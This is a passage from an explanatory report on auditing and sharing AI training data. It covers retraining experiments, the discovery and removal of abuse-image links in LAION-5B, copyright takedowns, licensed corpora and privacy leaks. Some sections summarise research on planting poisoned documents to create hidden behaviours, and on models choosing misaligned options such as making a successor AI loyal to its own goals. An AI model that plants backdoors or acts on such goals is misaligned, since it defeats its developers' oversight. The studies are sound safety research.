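Two of the passages were ordinary prose. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of them gave its tokens about 4% more probability, on average, than models that had seen the other. This held for all eight starts. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. For one passage, this is weak evidence of forgetting, because their test could reliably detect a final effect only if it was nearly twice as large as the early one.

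Changing the row also moved the final weights 44% as far as using a different random start did, although the models predicted unseen text about equally well. Someone who compared only the weights might have thought the row mattered a lot.

### What a researcher needs besides the data

To repeat such an experiment on another model, a researcher needs the training code, the settings and the order of the data. They also need computing power for at least two runs, and preferably several from different random starts, so they don't mistake chance variation for an effect. They don't need permission to share the altered data, though free-software advocates want that permission for other reasons. Of the releases Islam and Zaman audited, all 14 of the more open ones included training code, and none of the 27 open-weight ones did.

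Researchers can use a similar corpus to study, for example, what filtering does in general. But to find out what shaped a model that someone else released, they have to train a new one with the same data, data order and settings, except for the change they are testing.

### Pythia and the pronouns

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made a closely matched comparison of this sort to test whether the pronouns in the training text affect a model's gender bias. They took four of the models they had developed, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, back to the point where 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training, remained. They then repeated the rest of the training with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried this with the last 21% of training.

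One test measured which pronoun the models chose for a person with a given occupation. The retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often at every size, and the largest went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. Bias also fell on a second test, most clearly in the larger models, but the scores fluctuated during training. Biderman and colleagues couldn't tell whether they fluctuated because the models were changing or because the test was unreliable.

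The experiment shows that changing pronouns in the text used late in training can affect a model's bias, but not how much of the original bias came from pronouns, because the experiment left at least 79% of the training text unchanged.

### Removing hazardous biology text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they used a filter that checked for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

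The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full test, so the team also reported results on 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% of these right, and the two main filtered models got 35% and 34%. Random guessing would score 25%. Scores in unrelated subjects hardly changed.

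O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been left out of their training data. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The best safeguards that developers add to a finished model lasted less than a tenth as long. The team acknowledged that this amount of further training is small in absolute terms, and that other methods might have drawn out more knowledge.

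The filter removed much more than hazardous text. On a labelled test set that included web pages, it flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up only 44% of what it flagged. The result therefore shows the effect of removing a broad range of biology text. The filtered models were also trained twice on some of the remaining text, to replace what was deleted and keep the number of training tokens equal across models, so the models differed in more than the missing documents.

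### How this differs from fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning shows how new examples change a trained model. Unlearning methods try to suppress something the model has learned. In both cases, the original data has already shaped the weights, so neither method shows what the model would have been like without that data.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it meets harmful text. On ordinary test questions, the two were about equally good at keeping hazardous knowledge out of the answers. But when the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, probably because it had left the knowledge in the weights. The filtered models showed no more hazardous knowledge than before.

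Circuit breaking worked better when the prompt contained the hazardous information. The filtered models could use that information, while models with circuit breaking were much less able to, so a developer might want both methods. An author who wants to know what her book contributed to a model needs the model to be retrained, because a model that has stopped quoting the book may still have benefited from it.

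### Planting documents

Earlier research measured planted text as a percentage of the corpus, which implied that it would take more planted text to affect a larger model. An examiner who found a small group of suspicious documents in a huge corpus might therefore reasonably decide there were too few to matter.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using three random starts for each setup. Roughly the same number of planted documents produced a hidden behaviour at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The behaviour was a harmless stand-in for a harmful one. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened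 the effect.

Later work qualifies the finding. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied text planted in public discussions to favour one answer over another, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the effect was roughly the same at every size. After the same fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%.

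### Text about AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke. Several experiments in 2026 examined another tendency, how a model behaves in the role of an AI assistant.

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed mainly in how much text about AI they were trained on and what kind. The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned option and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor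 can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

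Language models wrote the added documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. The article questions are a weak test of those documents, because an average of about 2,800 of them described situations similar to the one in each question. None described situations similar to those in the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% on those questions is better evidence that the model learned something general.

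The four models then went through identical post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option for 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one, though someone who had only read the training text would probably have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training.

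Each model was trained only once, and adding documents also changed the order of the data. The fall to 9% is probably too large to be chance, but chance might explain the rise from 45% to 51%, especially as the textbook questions showed no rise. The test also measures only which of two options a model chooses, and a model might act differently when it has tools and a long task.

### Whether early text matters more

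Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a corpus, judging each document by a written set of values. One model learned from these comments throughout pretraining, another only near the end, and a third not at all. The first two models learned to predict exactly the same text overall. All three then had the same post-training.

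The team also trained a model that did not learn from harmful documents. Deleting the documents would have left a gap in the training data, so the team kept them in place but skipped the calculation by which the model would have learned to predict them. Every batch therefore matched the one in the ordinary run.

The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the comments hadn't targeted, the model with early comments chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. A smaller pair, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, differed by only about 4 points. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

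Tice and colleagues had found less benefit from starting early. When they added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training, the finished model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The studies used different texts and tests, so both results could be right. Late training may be enough to teach some answers, but broader values may take longer to form.

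Minder and colleagues also found that the early comments reduced risky choices only when the post-training conversations expressed the same values in a similar style. An outsider who could change the pretraining text but not the conversations might wrongly conclude that the comments had no effect.

Another test traced a behaviour to the stage of training that produced it. The team removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the written values. The model with early comments still cited those articles 21% as often as usual, on average, while the model without comments never did. The first model must therefore have learned to cite them during pretraining.

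*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of internal activity linked to character traits appear early in pretraining and still affect the finished model. Saved checkpoints were enough to show when the patterns appeared, but the study did not identify which parts of the data produce them.

### Whether results carry over to larger models

None of these experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and most used much smaller ones. Tice and colleagues describe their models as well behind the frontier, and Minder and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold for frontier models. No single correction would work for every result from a small model, because size affects the results differently. As models grew, the effect of planted documents stayed about the same in one study and shrank after fine-tuning in another,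 while the benefit of early comments increased.

The best evidence for using small models comes from Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of several sizes on ten different selections of data and checked whether the selections that helped small models also helped large ones. The same selections usually helped both, even when the small model used 175 times less computing power. This sometimes held even when the small models did no better than guessing on the test. With 370 times less computing power, the match was noticeably worse on two of the six tests.

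This is encouraging for choosing between data sources, but the largest model had only 760 million parameters, and the study measured how well models predict text, not how they behave. On the moral dilemmas, Minder and colleagues' smaller models all performed about the same. If the team had tested only these, they would have concluded that the comments hardly mattered. The larger pair had both more parameters and more training text, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

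### Ways to spend less

Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor. O'Brien and colleagues report about 15,600 hours for each of their runs, or five days on 128 processors, under a computing contract worth $476,000. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) treats the pretraining of existing models as a sunk cost, and says that varying it systematically at full scale would take far more computing power than is feasible. The study instead used small models and artificial data, which allowed many comparisons but made the experiment less like real systems.

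Researchers can also put several experiments into one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* describes ten experiments carried out together while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens of text. Some experiments added facts about invented people and things, for example, and others added test questions. Together they changed only 1.8% of the data, and the run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. The researchers used short training runs to check whether the experiments affected each other, and found almost no sign that they did. Sharing a run would be harder for a change like O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which removes a large part of the corpus, or for two experiments that both try to change a model's general behaviour.

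Resuming training from a saved checkpoint, as the Pythia developers did, takes less compute than training from the start. Souly and colleagues also used a half-trained Pythia model for some of their experiments. Tice and colleagues' late addition took one billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original training. The *Train Once, Answer All* team has released software for resuming training with two generations of OLMo models. But resuming can't remove what a model learned before the checkpoint, and if Minder and colleagues are right about text seen early in training, experiments that change the data late will underestimate some effects.

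Reusing someone else's model as the comparison also saves money. Tice and colleagues started their baseline from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, so they didn't have to pay for most of one training run. This was possible because they could train their other models on the same text.

### Asking the developer to do it

A developer already has the data, the code and the processors, and could retrain a model at an outsider's request. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* notes that developers often use small experiments to decide what to include in their training data. An outsider could first ask for the results of those experiments, which the developer could share with almost no effort. If those results weren't enough to answer the question, the outsider could specify a new change to the data and receive the retrained model or its test scores.

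The planted-documents study shows that this kind of cooperation is possible, since its authors came from the AI company Anthropic as well as the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities. But they trained new models rather than altering the data behind a commercial one.

The outsider would have to trust that the developer had made the agreed change and no others, since proofs like ZKAudit's require far too much computation for a large language model. Receiving both models would help, because the outsider could then choose their own tests. The developer could also refuse to retrain the model, because neither the EU's AI Act nor California's disclosure law clearly entitles anyone to demand it.

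Cost would also limit what developers agreed to. A newspaper that wanted to know how much its articles had improved a chatbot might get two small models, one trained with the articles and one without. The difference between them would be evidence of the articles' value, but the newspaper couldn't simply scale it up to estimate the articles' effect on the chatbot.

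## Checks that need copies to be passed on

A researcher who has the data, the model and enough computing power can carry out any of the checks described so far without giving anyone else a copy. Redistribution matters afterwards because it allows other researchers to repeat the check on the same data, and anyone who finds a fault to publish a corrected version. It also preserves the evidence if the original holder withdraws the data.

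But passing on copies also spreads any problems in the data, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators.

### The search of LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, made the dataset from web pages archived by Common Crawl. It published a table of about 5.85 billion image addresses with captions and other details, such as an automatic estimate of whether each image was sexually explicit. The table contained no images, so users had to download each one from its original website.

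In August 2022, someone told Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset, that an entry seemed to describe child abuse. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a LAION engineer replied seven months later. A later tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard encouraged David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to investigate.

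American law forbids most researchers to view or possess such images, so Thiel couldn't simply download a sample and look. He described his method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team picked out the entries most likely to be illegal and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material.
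2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view the images, checked the matches.
3. The team used numerical representations of the images to find others similar to the confirmed ones, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
4. A program from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, looked for abuse images that nobody had catalogued. The Canadian centre received the most suspicious results.
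5. The team compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a database from the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that researchers examined more than 32 million entries. They found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. A random sample of that many entries would have contained only about 18 of the suspected instances.

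### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. To publish a corrected version, LAION had to do more than delete a few thousand rows, because anyone with an old copy could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of addresses of abuse images.

According to LAION (2024), child-protection organisations gave it about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and their addresses. In early 2023 LAION had computed fingerprints of the images in its own dataset, to guard against people swapping in different ones. It could therefore look for matches without opening any links, and it removed 2,236 matching entries. It also removed about 65 million other entries, so that comparing the old and new versions would not produce a short list of the matches. LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B,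 in August 2024.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images, but the limit covers only images known to its partners. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if someone crops or resizes the image, and checking against a list of known images can't find unknown ones. Thiel guessed, from what he called a gut feeling, that the real number could be two to five times what his team had found.

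### Old copies and the models trained on them

On its website, LAION asked users to delete the dataset or clean their copies. Stanford gave similar advice, according to Fortune (2023). People who still held the original could later use Re-LAION-5B to find and delete the affected entries. But LAION had let people download the dataset freely, and it couldn't make them delete or clean their copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean open datasets or stop their distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

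The models were even harder to withdraw. Runway ML removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, eight months after the report, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Others put it back, and Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive contains a file identical to the original. People had also built other models on version 1.5, probably thousands by Thiel's estimate.

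Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset. People had used models that appeared to derive from Stable Diffusion to make explicit pictures of real schoolchildren. It isn't clear how much the abuse images in the training data contributed. The Stanford report says they probably had some influence, but a model that has learned from legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. Removing 2,236 links may therefore do little to make the next model safer. Thiel wanted dataset makers to consider dropping whole categories, such as explicit images or images of children.

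### What openness contributed

Thiel said his team could do the analysis only because the training data was open. This strongly supports access, but only partly supports redistribution. The team needed the table and permission to run outside tools on it, which a cooperative data holder could have provided under controlled conditions. Free redistribution mattered more for the first step, when people who had no agreement with LAION noticed suspicious entries on another company's site.

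Amazon, whose training corpus is closed, scans public web data for abuse images before training on it. In January 2026, *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the company had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025. In a letter to a US senator that April, Amazon (2026) said that it had flagged 1,098,047 items and that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376, so the other 99.6% were false alarms.

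Amazon removed the material before training without having to give any outsider a copy. LAION could have run a similar check against known images before publishing its table, and Thiel thought it should have. But outsiders had no way to test Amazon's first figure, which was about 250 times too high, and they still have to take the company's corrected figure on trust.

The scandal may also have made other developers more secretive. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), which audits a model used to select images for one of LAION's datasets, says developers have become cautious about disclosing the training data for their image models. If developers who publish their data get bad press, others have a reason to keep theirs private, whether or not it is any cleaner.

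### The Pile and Dolma

Copyright can also force a dataset offline. The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, was taken offline after a copyright complaint, and the Open Source Initiative cited its removal as an argument against requiring developers to publish their data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the removal as a takedown under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that lets rights holders demand that websites remove material.

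Research on the Pile continued after the takedown. Kandpal and colleagues themselves trained a model on it for comparison in 2025. Because copies had spread, scientists could still repeat and extend work on Pythia. Those copies also meant that the takedown achieved much less than an author whose book was in the Pile might have hoped.

Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, has stayed online. Its developers first released it under a restrictive licence and later switched to ODC-By, a permissive one. As Kandpal and colleagues point out, ODC-By covers only the collection, so the switch didn't mean that the documents' authors had given permission. The Open Source Initiative wrote in 2024 that Dolma seemed to face the same legal uncertainty as the Pile, although nobody had yet sued over it.

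### Corpora built for sharing

Some developers avoid the problem by collecting only text that anyone may share. The Common Pile contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, government documents and computer code. Every document is supposed to be in the public domain or under a licence that allows people to use, change and share it for any purpose, including commercial ones.

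A licence notice alone doesn't show that text is freely licensed. People often repost copyrighted work under a free licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. A web page may also mention a Creative Commons licence that applies only to one photograph. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence notices, checked by hand the 1,000 largest websites this turned up, and kept only those whose licence covered all their content. They left out text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce freely licensed text. Some mislabelled documents may still have got through.

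The team then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens from a filtered version of the corpus. It beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on code and factual knowledge. It did worse on tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or hobby sites. A second version trained on two trillion tokens was also competitive, though the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that a smaller model trained on the Common Pile did better than the other open models of about its size.

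But the models Comma was compared with came from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting web text. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, training models of 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from different corpora and keeping everything else the same.

| Training corpus | What it contains | Average score on 11 tests |
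|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Selected web pages, mostly without explicit permission | 57% |
| MixtureVitae | Permissively licensed text, lower-risk additions and synthetic data | 56% |
| Comma's training data | Openly licensed and public-domain text | 50% |
| Common Corpus, English part | Openly licensed and public-domain text | 47% |

On this evidence, models trained only on openly licensed text still perform worse, at least when they are small. MixtureVitae nearly closes the gap, but mainly through its scores on two tests that seem to favor training on instructions and reasoning exercises. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64% to 59%. MixtureVitae's rules for including text are also looser than the Common Pile's. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes its approach as "permissive-first", and its synthetic text would not have met Kandpal and colleagues' standard.

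Openly licensed text is much scarcer in other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of German. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) offers 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained, plus English, code, German and Danish from existing collections. By comparison, the first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens.

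These corpora are well suited to research that anyone can repeat, but they cannot show whether a commercial chatbot learned from a particular book, because the chatbot was trained on a different dataset.

### Data that nobody can recall

A free licence settles copyright, but it isn't consent from the people a document describes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much personal information can circulate this way. It audits CommonPool, a table of 12.8 billion image links and captions that resembles LAION-5B. In a random 0.1% of the dataset, the researchers found credit cards, passports, driving licences, children's birth certificates and 168 CVs that they could match to real people online. This suggests that the full dataset has between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs.

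By then, people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets 2.2 million times. The curators had provided a tool that blurs faces by default, but it missed an estimated 100 million faces or more, and users can switch it off. The curators intended the dataset for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use.

Getting personal data removed from a dataset is hard even for someone who knows it is there. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A member of LAION replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. That website could delete the pictures, but not the copies that researchers and companies had already made. Hong and colleagues traced one document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same name, and also found the document on a separate image-hosting site.

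LAION-5B was public for over a year while linking to abuse images that child-protection organisations already knew about. Many people could inspect the dataset, but very few had both the tools and the legal authority to check it for these images. It is a strong counterexample to the claim, made by an advocate of public training data in the forum post *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, that anything that needed removing from public datasets such as Common Crawl would already have gone because so many people can inspect them.

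Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that leaving hazardous scientific text out of the training data makes a model harder to misuse. But if a developer publishes both the filtered and unfiltered versions of its corpus, anyone can compare them and extract the removed text. Much of that text is harmless, and some of the rest is already in public journals, but publishing both versions would still make the hazardous text easier to collect. A reasonable compromise is to publish the filtered corpus and let only vetted researchers see what was removed. They could check whether the filter discarded too much, while everyone else could still study the data that the model learned from.

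### Links, recipes, fingerprints and gates

Several arrangements try to keep the benefits of sharing without handing everyone a full copy.

A link list, such as LAION-5B or CommonPool, leaves the content on its original websites. People who change their minds about a picture they posted can delete it, and nobody can then fetch it through the list. But this also means the dataset shrinks as content goes offline. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample of CommonPool two years after its release, 21.4% of the links failed. Thiel found that about 30% of the LAION-5B links he checked were dead.

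Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than others, so a later search would find fewer of them than the models had trained on. Dead links would do less damage if they were a random selection, because an examiner could still use the remaining images to estimate, for example, the share of pictures from India. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that link lists are open to poisoning, since whoever controls an old address can put a different image there.

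Some lists depend on a single company. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) gives the example of a collection of tweets that contains only identification numbers. Researchers have to get the text from X, so X decides whether anyone can repeat their work.

A recipe is a script that rebuilds a corpus from a source such as Common Crawl. It is more durable than a list of live links because Common Crawl keeps its own copies of web pages. A researcher can also publish a correction by changing a line of the script, without distributing any text. But the recipe stops working if the source disappears, and a different version of the software may produce a slightly different corpus. Li and colleagues showed in their comparison of text extractors that such differences can affect a model's answers.

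Fingerprints, usually called hashes, help with that last problem. Two teams whose files have the same hashes have the same data. Hashes also expose swapped images, and they let LAION search for abuse images that were no longer online, but they can't restore a missing file.

In gated sharing, the data holder gives full copies to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. The holder keeps a record of who has the data and can tell them about a fault. LAION had no such record in 2023, so it could only appeal to the public.

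| Arrangement | Can others repeat a check? | Can someone publish a correction? | Does the evidence survive withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps a copy |
| Link list | Only on the links that still work | Yes, as a new list | The list does, but the content may not |
| Recipe | Yes, with the same source and software | Yes, as a new recipe | Only while the source remains |
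| Hashes alone | No, but they show whether two copies match | They can identify items to remove | They can show that a surviving copy is genuine |
| Gated copies | Yes, for approved people | Yes, within the group | Yes, if members may keep their copies |

Holders can combine these arrangements. Re-LAION-5B is a list of links with hashes, and people who want it must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. LAION also strongly advises against using it in commercial products. However, it released the list under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and lets anyone who obtains the list pass it on to people who haven't met the access conditions. ImageNet's terms are more consistent, because they also bind anyone with whom a researcher shares the images.
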